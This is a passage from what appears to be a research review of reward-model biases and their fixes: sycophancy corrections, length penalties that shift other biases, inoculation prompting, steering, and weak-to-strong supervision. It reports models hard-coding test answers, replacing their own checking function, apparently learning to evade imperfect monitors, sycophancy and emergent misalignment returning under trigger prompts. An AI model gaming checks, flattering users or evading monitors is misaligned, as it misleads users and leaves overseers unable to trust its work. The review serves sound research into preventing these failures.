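Bold formatting shouldn't change an answer's reward, but agreeing with the user sometimes should, because the user may be right. Fein and colleagues built a direction for agreement from pairs in which the user suggests an answer and the reply either repeats it or gives another one. On one question set, removing that direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the reward model had previously got wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths, removing the direction increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced agreement with correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

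The researchers then trained a linear classifier on h to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, while a classifier trained to distinguish verbose from concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The last layer of these reward models therefore seems to have no single direction that represents only undeserved agreement.

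Fein and colleagues also count model style among the resistant biases. Rewards correlated with how closely an answer matched the writing of particular language models, by up to 0.37 for one of them. The evidence that this bias can't be corrected is weaker, because removing one direction in the classifier test lowered the style scores from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, most of the way to chance.

Other papers report success against sycophancy, but on narrower tests. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 40% of their training comparisons, usually in the preferred answer. When they added the phrase to wrong answers in the test, an ordinary reward model chose the correct answer 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% for DIR. A fixed phrase is easy to label and never improves an answer, whereas real flattery can run through the whole content of a reply. Liu and colleagues' judge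 rated the policies they trained as less sycophantic, but the ratings don't show whether those policies also agreed less often with users who were right.

### Penalizing changes of opinion

Sycophancy is easier to isolate if it is defined as changing an answer to suit the user, which is how Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) measure it in *From Constitutions to Control*. Suppose a user says they dislike a maths solution and asks the model to rate it from 1 to 5. The grader removes the user's opinion from the request, gets a fresh answer from the same model, and compares the two. If the rating was 3 with the opinion and 5 without it, the model lowered its rating to suit the user. The grader does not penalise a low rating that the model would have given anyway.

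This is one of 329 criteria that the researchers derived, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, from the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They used the 89 criteria that were most informative in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Each of three open models scored candidate answers on these criteria and separately ranked the answers according to the constitution. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the rankings, so the reward is a weighted sum of named behaviours. The method needs no human ratings of the answers but relies on the model's judgment for both the scores and the rankings.

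For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. An ordinary reward model would have hidden this among its parameters, but here a developer can read it off and correct it:

r′ = r − β · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence)

Including σ, the standard deviation of the original rewards, makes β comparable between models. The formula also penalizes performative independence, which means shifting an answer away from the user's opinion, so that training doesn't replace flattery with contradiction.

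Gaebler and colleagues used the corrected reward to select the best of several candidate answers for each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on the selected answers. They then measured the difference between the models' ratings of the same text when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. Stronger penalties made this difference substantially smaller in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and maths solutions, and the improvement carried over to feedback about arguments. With the strongest penalties, the difference was smaller than in the existing models they tested for comparison. Some of it remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

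The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights, and got similar results. This rule sets the direction of the correction but not its size. The researchers tried several values of β, and a developer would have to decide how to trade off sycophancy against the other behaviours in the reward.

A reward built from named criteria can also block biases that those criteria can't express. When Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women, ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the policy, which applied them to film recommendations too. The criteria-based reward passed on much less of the bias. It had a criterion for whether people were treated differently because of their gender, but none for which gender should get which job.

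The penalty on sycophancy only detects answers that change with the user's opinion. A model that independently makes the same mistake as the user will give the same wrong answer with or without that opinion, so the penalty will be zero.

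## When removing one bias strengthens another

A length penalty lowers the reward for every extra word, and expressions of doubt are among the words a model can drop with the least other loss of reward. "It was probably 1912, though I'm not certain" becomes "It was 1912". The answer is shorter, as the developer wanted, but it also sounds more certain, and many reward models already give higher scores to answers that sound certain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They call a property of answers spurious if it goes with high ratings without making the answers better. In reward bias substitution, a correction reduces the reward for one spurious property, and training then changes another one instead of producing better answers.

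Removing one bias can strengthen another when the two features are correlated in a model's answers. Suppose longer answers tend to hedge more, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. A reward for length that makes answers one standard deviation longer then also makes them about half a standard deviation less confident. When the developer removes that reward, confidence rises by the same amount. This happens even if the reward model doesn't favour confidence, but if it does, the policy was already under pressure to sound certain. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested each had several biases, so correcting one can affect the others.

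### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, four in this case. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The rewards came from the Skywork model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had caught rewarding invented details, minus a length penalty:

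r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers trained with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds per setting and 600 steps per run. With λ at 8, a response gains 0.8 points by dropping a ten-token hedge.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

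| Measure | Before GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers and left MMLU scores unchanged. But at the highest setting, λ = 8, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Even at λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%.

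The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model, so the penalty caused the damage. However, 600 steps may be too few to show what ordinary training does to confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards makes models overconfident, because it doesn't penalize guessing. They prevented this by also rewarding accurate confidence, which requires knowing the right answers.

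The experiment is better evidence that a length penalty can do harm than that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Training without a penalty had also added only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training, so there was little excess length to remove. The strongest penalty made answers shorter than they were before training.

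In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and colleagues found a different side effect. They applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saw over-cautious refusals late in training, but did not count how often the unpenalized policy refused.

### Test answers and the policy's own answers

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as those in RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. Length, confidence and quality may be correlated differently in the new answers that the trained policy writes, so a correction that works on the test set can fail on those answers.

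Lamparth and colleagues showed this with local regression, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was close to zero before the correction, at 0.07 on AlpacaEval's general requests and −0.01 on maths problems. The correction created a preference for short answers on the general requests, where the correlation fell to −0.14, and for long answers on the maths problems, where it rose to 0.13.

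On AlpacaEval, the answers selected after local regression did slightly better than the uncorrected selections for two reward models and slightly worse for two others. One of the latter was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose accuracy on maths also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The answers selected after projection did better than the uncorrected selections for four of the five reward models, but with AllenAI-Llama-8B they won only 46.2% of comparisons, even though projection had brought the correlation with length close to zero.

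Even a good overall benchmark score is only a limited guide to the policy that a reward model will train. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest of four policies, while one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

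### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the one the correction targeted changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
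| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the experiment with λ at 8 in the bottom right cell, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as spurious. The outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate the correction, so a length correction fitted to human ratings may have a different effect from one fitted to an AI judge's ratings.

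The right-hand column counts changes in either direction. A length correction that made a model more accurate and less sycophantic would therefore count as a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome that result.

### Why a fixed test cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that four of these outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed test set, even for someone who knows the true reward of every answer in it. The proof constructs an example:

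1. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The true reward is quality. The flawed reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality.
2. Choose a test set in which the three features are uncorrelated. Any benchmark score is calculated from these answers and their rewards, both true and flawed.
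3. Take four starting models that differ in how length goes with confidence and quality in their own answers. None of this affects the test set, so the correction gets the same score in all four cases.
4. Train each model on the flawed reward and again on the corrected one. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, rewarding length raises average length by 1 and raises each other feature by its correlation with length. Removing the reward for length reverses those changes.

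| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the model's longer answers were better, so the flawed reward for length had been raising quality by accident. Confidence falls in the substitution row, unlike in the experiment, but it would rise by 0.5 if its correlation with length were changed to −0.5.

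Adding questions or features to the test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model. But the proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. The proof also depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who samples answers from that model, and knows β and each answer's true reward r, can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

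Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as though β had doubled and stays closer to its starting point.

### What to measure instead

Comparing the two policies' own answers, however, is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the changes that this comparison measures. The developer needs the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under each policy, and must also decide which features are spurious.

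Their advice follows from this:

- Use the corrected reward in a short training run, or to select the best of many answers, with at least two unrelated starting models.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers, along with correctness. The judge of correctness should not share the reward model's criteria.
- Check for length bias among answers to the same prompt, and not only across all prompts.
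- Report how widely the rewards are spread before and after the correction.
- If the true reward falls, try weaker corrections. If one of them beats having no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, removing the feature probably removes something useful too.

A developer who follows all of this can still claim only that none of the measured features replaced the removed bias. The policy may have changed in some way that nobody measured.

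Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to show its correction had succeeded. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for local regression and projection the evidence came from the new tests described above. Fein and Lamparth also worked on the projection paper, so they were reporting their own method's failure. Another twelve reported better policies without measuring enough of the other features, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. These are mostly gaps in the evidence, and many of the corrections may have worked.

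### Length and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length and sycophancy are related by reanalysing 14,375 replies that Cheng and colleagues had collected from eight models. Each reply was to someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for differences between models and prompts (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Disagreeing politely probably takes more words. A length penalty on advice like this could therefore favour flattery.

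When the researchers instead used the models' separate verdicts on who was in the wrong, they found no reliable relationship with length. Sycophancy did not clearly change in the GRPO experiment either. There, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and the rate was 58%, 65% and 60% as the penalty increased.

Two biases can also increase together. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either long answers or flattery also produced more of the other. So a developer can't assume that shorter answers will be more sycophantic, or less, without checking the policy in question.

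### Correcting the reward model again

A developer who discovers a substitution can add the new bias to the list and retrain the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. The researchers recorded how a policy had exploited a reward model, then trained a new reward model on comparisons in which the losing answer contained at least one of those exploits. The next policy exploited that model too, mostly in different ways. The researchers recommend looking for exploits and penalizing them while the policy trains.

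Beigi and colleagues also compared a one-time repair of a reward model with their full system, which checks for exploits throughout training. For the one-time repair, they used exploits the system had found to retrain the reward model. This helped more than the strongest existing method they tested, but did worse than the full system by 6.7 points on sycophancy and 13.9 points on a test of gaming code tasks.

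General methods for preventing reward hacking also have limits. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward models designed to resist it, in a setting where biased answers tended to be better. The share of biased answers rose during reinforcement learning with all three. It reached 100% with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. It peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but the answers improved little with these two. When bias and quality are this closely correlated, reducing the bias can also remove much of what makes the answers good.

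### Does this require clean feedback after all?

Measuring the true reward requires clean feedback, but a developer can do part of the comparison without it. The developer can count words with a program, record the model's stated confidence, and have a grader check whether an answer changes with the user's opinion. These measurements show whether another feature has changed, but not whether the answers got better or worse, so they can't distinguish contaminated success from harmful substitution.

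Detecting a large loss of accuracy takes far fewer trusted labels than training a reward model does. With 200 trusted verdicts on each policy's answers, a drop from 56% to 41% would be about three standard errors from zero. If even 200 are unavailable because the task is too hard for the raters, the developer could use easier questions with known answers, as Lamparth and colleagues did. This works only if the easier questions reveal the same problem. In their experiment, a developer with trusted answers only for MMLU would have seen shorter answers with no loss of accuracy and kept the length penalty. The largest model they trained with that penalty had only 3 billion parameters, so it's unclear which questions would reveal the problem in the much larger models that companies deploy.

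## Changing what a flawed reward teaches

A developer who can't correct the feedback can still change what a model learns from it. For example, a training prompt might ask for a program that finds the smallest prime divisor of any number, and include a single test case with input 10 and answer 2. A program that always returns 2 passes the test without solving the problem. A model trained on many such examples learns to cheat. But if every training prompt also asks for a program that cheats, the same examples only show a model following instructions, and the trained model cheats much less on prompts that don't ask for it.

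### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied this technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. For the coding examples, they added an instruction to the prompts that the code "should only work on the provided test case" and should fail on anything else. They fine-tuned the model on the altered prompts with the unchanged answers, then tested it on ordinary prompts.

Training a model with an instruction that makes it cheat can reduce how much cheating it learns, probably because training then has less to change. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and 90% of the training examples cheat, which is odds of 9 to 1. To match the examples, training has to multiply the odds of cheating by 81. If an instruction first raises the model's cheating to 50%, training only has to multiply the odds by 9. When the developer removes the instruction, that factor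 turns the original odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, so the model cheats 50% of the time instead of 90%. If the instruction produced 90% cheating from the start, the model would have nothing to learn from the examples and would still cheat 10% of the time on ordinary prompts.

Wichers and colleagues tried four kinds of flawed data:

- Qwen-2-7B trained on coding solutions that all cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.
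- Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The inoculation prompt asked for higher scores when a review mentioned ambiance. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the flawed data had cost.
- Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised it. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy.
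- Qwen-2-7B learned to argue from persuasive Reddit comments that were also abusive. Four of the five prompts that asked for an abusive reply lowered the harassment score after training.

Irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much worse than inoculation prompts, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation also did better than training normally and adding a warning against the behaviour at test time. Using inoculation prompts with clean data did not significantly reduce performance, which matters because a developer often doesn't know which examples are flawed.

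*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated three of these tests on newer models with about 30 billion parameters and added one in which the training answers game a stated metric. The table shows how much unwanted behaviour appeared on prompts that didn't ask for it, after ordinary training and after inoculation. This version of inoculation also mixes in some examples without the flaw, so it needs a few clean answers.

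| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding test answers (% of programs) | 96.3 → 4.9 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 87.1 → 5.7 |
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100) | 78.4 → 16.9 | 80.7 → 17.7 | 44.2 → 31.3 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer (% of replies) | 29.8 → 17.7 | – | 14.9 → 14.7 |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

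Inoculation almost eliminated hard-coding. It did far less against sycophancy, and OLMo became more abusive with it than without it. (Gemma has no sycophancy result because the flawed data did not make it sycophantic.)

### Explaining a flaw away

Bhalla and colleagues, who audited the Dolci preference data, argue that inoculation is one of several ways to do the same thing. They start from the exact solution to policy training, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). If the reward r is the sum of a part the developer wants, w, and a part that comes from the flaw, u, then

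trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(w/β) × e^(u/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To "explain away" the flaw is to let something temporary account for the last factor, so that the model's weights don't have to. An inoculation prompt does this by raising the starting probability of flawed answers while training lasts. Activation steering does it by shifting the model's internal numbers. Reward shaping subtracts u from the reward, like the corrections described earlier, and data filtering removes the examples or individual tokens through which the flaw affects the feedback.

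The formula treats w and u as independent. If flattery usually comes with politeness, explaining away one will also affect the other.

To compare the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues implanted traits in Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of its training data. The traits were mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict. Without any of these methods, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four methods could reduce the implanted traits substantially. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for the broad traits, such as overconfidence, because they aren't confined to particular words.

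Token filtering did much better on a flaw that Dolci already had. Dolci's comparisons teach models to overuse bold text, tables, emojis, em dashes and horizontal lines, all of which a program can locate exactly. Token filtering and reward shaping brought the use of each close to its rate before preference training, generally with little loss of accuracy. But when the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, the others usually declined too. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

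Results were weaker on less mechanical flaws. Dolci also teaches models to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation gave no consistent improvement on this flaw, so the researchers dropped it from that comparison. When they steered the model towards refusal while it trained on the chosen answers, the same steering direction later had less effect, perhaps because training had taught the model to bypass it. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, and reward shaping was the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

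For sycophancy about physics, even the best method's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy in general by strengthening the reward correction. This brought sycophancy roughly back to its level before preference training, and strengthening the correction further reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy any more. This kind of correction changes what the model learns from the comparisons, but the model had learned most of its sycophancy earlier.

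### Steering and ablation during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the inoculation prompt with a change to the model's internal numbers. To make a persona vector for sycophancy, a developer collects answers that a model wrote under instructions to flatter and answers that it wrote under instructions not to. The developer then runs the model on both sets and subtracts its average internal numbers:

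v = average over flattering answers − average over non-flattering answers

During training, the developer adds εv to the activations h at one layer for every token, where the vector v pushes the model towards flattery and ε sets the strength of the push. The developer removes the vector after training. Making the vector requires contrasting examples of the trait, but no corrected labels for the training data.

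Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared steering with inoculation by training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 91.7 for malice with neither method, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. Both methods also interfered with harmless learning. When the researchers wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, the model learned to write 99.4% in capitals with neither method, 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. Stronger settings almost eliminated the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

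Steering worked clearly better than inoculation when the model was already malicious. After further training on malicious data, the model scored 61 points lower with steering than without, while inoculation changed the score by only 0.7 points. The researchers had drawn each inoculation prompt at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, but still much less well than steering.

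The "explaining away" account fits inoculation better than it fits steering. If a prompt accounts for malicious answers, it should make those answers easier for the model to predict, and the average loss did fall from 3.70 to 3.36. Steering, at the strength used in the main tests, raised the loss to 3.97. The vector apparently makes the model more malicious than the answers are, and training then reduces the excess. That would help explain why steering can reduce a trait the model already has. It doesn't work for every trait, though. Steering lowered the score for a tendency to make things up only from 99.3 to 86.0.

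Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, removes the concept during training instead of adding it. It uses the same kind of projection that Fein and colleagues applied to finished reward models, but applies it inside the policy during training. The projection is applied both when the model computes its predictions and when training computes the update. The model then can't use the concept's direction to fit the flawed examples, so it has to fit them another way, preferably by learning what the developer wants.

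*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods in nine setups. In each, the training data showed one wanted trait, such as answering in French, and one unwanted trait, such as giving harmful advice. On average, inoculation and steering each gave a better trade-off than concept ablation between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, though, and the ranking varied a lot between setups.

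Inoculation works poorly when a prompt can't produce the unwanted behaviour. For example, a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even when an inoculation prompt asks for it, so the prompt doesn't stop the model from learning hate speech from the data. Riché and colleagues get around this by training a small add-on, called an adapter, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They freeze the adapter, attach it while the model learns the main task, and then remove it. This suppressed the unwanted trait in all three setups where prompts could not produce it, while steering worked in two of them. However, the basic version of the adapter kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation or steering did, on average over the nine setups.

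### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that invites cheating can also lead it to find more ways to cheat.

In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in production reinforcement learning. They studied its effect on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation led to a 75 to 90% reduction in the emergent misalignment that came from reward hacking. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

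That figure describes how far the damage spread from reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* points out that the study did not examine whether the model still hacked rewards at test time. The study also did not examine whether inoculation made the model less capable. *Steering RL Training* measures both in Qwen3-4B, a small model rewarded for solving programming problems. The training setup let the model write its own version of the function that checked its answers. The model found this loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it cheated on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the checking function.

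The researchers compared inoculation with two methods that use a monitor to flag cheating answers. A penalty lowers the reward of each flagged answer, while screening excludes flagged answers from the update. When the monitor was always right, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some cheating remained under screening because the model could still earn rewards for correct answers that also replaced the checking function, and it did this increasingly often. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

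Imperfect monitors also helped, but higher accuracy did not always mean less cheating. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers, and used it to assign penalties. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training, but the trained models did not cheat. With a monitor that made random errors and was right 90% of the time, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the cheating rate averaged 15% across the three. The probe may have worked better because it detected an early sign of cheating, but the researchers did not establish this. In some runs with imperfect monitors, the model seemed to learn how to avoid detection.

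Inoculation was less reliable than penalties. Some runs rarely cheated at test time, while others learned to cheat almost completely. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because *Steering RL Training* did not test whether inoculation kept cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, adds a task in which Qwen3-4B holds medical conversations and earns part of its reward for sycophancy. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the flaw and did not significantly increase reward hacking. The paper also reports large differences between runs and difficulties with imperfect monitors.

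An always-correct monitor is a form of clean feedback because it identifies every bad answer. In the coding task, it relied on a complete set of tests that the model could not alter. A developer with such tests could reward the model for passing them. Inoculation requires much less information, so its weaker guarantee is not surprising.

### Less agreement without more correction

A model that stops agreeing with a user's mistake may still not correct it, whereas a program that doesn't cheat is usually at least an attempt at the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests this on a rebuilt version of the greatest-common-divisor task, using 16 inoculation prompts, each in two positions, with four training runs for each. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and the best one by 55.3 points.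 But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of replies in every condition.

The models instead refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer. These replies appeared whenever inoculation reduced agreement by at least 10 points. A developer who measured only agreement would have mistaken this for success.

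Wichers and colleagues measured sycophancy by whether replies agreed with the user, and measured accuracy on questions where the user had not proposed an answer, so their improvement could include replies that neither agreed with the user nor corrected the mistake. In Grant and colleagues' sycophancy test, single inoculation prompts lowered the average score from 94.1 to 5.6, but an AI judge scored how sycophantic the replies were, which also doesn't show whether they were right.

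The users in Wichers and colleagues' training examples were always right, so the model never saw a correction. Inoculation can keep a model from learning to agree with everything, but the model can't learn to correct people from data that contains no corrections. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* recommends treating the component behaviours of sycophancy separately, which would mean describing each of them.

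### Suppressed behaviour can return

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt resembles the training prompts. In tests by Africa and Holmes, the inoculated Qwen model hard-coded 4.9% of its programs on ordinary prompts, but about 76% when a prompt asked for hard-coding in the same or similar words as the inoculation prompt. Before any of this training, the model hard-coded 31.5% of its programs when asked.

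The trigger can also look harmless. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but the instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (helpful, honest and harmless) brought many of them back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain such cases. Prompts were more likely to bring a behaviour back if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, so reading a prompt is not a reliable way to tell whether it is safe. The evidence is a correlation from small models and two behaviours.

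Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger impossible to type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, taught the model its meaning using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour, and used it as the inoculation prompt. Before deployment, they deleted the token. In tests with harmful advice about extreme sports, the Qwen model inoculated with an English prompt gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when given the original English instruction, compared with 0.1% for the one inoculated with the token. But the behaviour was still in the model, and an attacker with access to the weights could find strange strings of text that brought part of it back in two of the three models. The method also did little to reduce sycophancy, as the Qwen model agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 29.8% after ordinary training.

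Part of inoculation's apparent benefit may not come from what the prompt describes. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed training prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt. When the prompt is absent, the model then shows less of everything it learned, including the behaviour the developer wanted. Grant and colleagues saw a much smaller effect, with models trained with neutral prompts keeping about 95% of their malice. But their models also became less malicious when the standing system prompt differed from the one in training. The size of the effect seems to depend on the training setup, so a developer should check that the wanted behaviour persists without the inoculation prompt.

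### How good the description has to be

Before training, a developer can compare inoculation prompts by how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of Wichers and colleagues' five tests, this predicted how well a prompt would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, some instructions worked as inoculation prompts even though none made the untrained model cheat. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found only a weak relationship. Testing prompts this way also requires a way to detect the behaviour, which may not exist for subtle flaws.

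Small differences in a prompt's wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in the greatest-common-divisor task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers, so a developer who described the flaw as flattery would mostly have failed to correct the false answers.

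More complex behaviour may need a more specific prompt. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They found that more specific and accurate descriptions worked better. For models trained on insecure code, a general description was enough to limit emergent misalignment. In *Steering RL Training*, the most protective prompt explained the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding performance the most. A developer who can describe a loophole that precisely may be able to close it instead.

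The other methods need the description in a different form. Steering needs contrasting answers, an inoculation adapter needs examples of the flaw, and filters and penalties need a way to recognize it in each answer. None of these methods needs the right answer to every question, which makes them useful when the task is too hard for the raters. But someone still has to know what the flaw is. OpenAI's testers could only say that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, which would not have been enough to write an inoculation prompt.

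## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

All the methods in the previous section require some description of the flaw. A developer who can't give one may still have a model that has learned more about the task than its raters know. For example, a model that can write complicated programs has probably learned a good deal about whether a program does what the user asked, even where no rater could check. Flawed labels might then be enough to show the model which task to do, and its answers could be more accurate than the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

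### The original experiment

The approach comes from a study at OpenAI, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available to test, so they used a small model in place of the human rater:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, with clean labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
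2. Let the weak supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on clean labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ends up between the other two:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the student matched the ceiling model despite the flawed labels, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

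Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about text | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
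| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Several small steps in model size instead of one large one |
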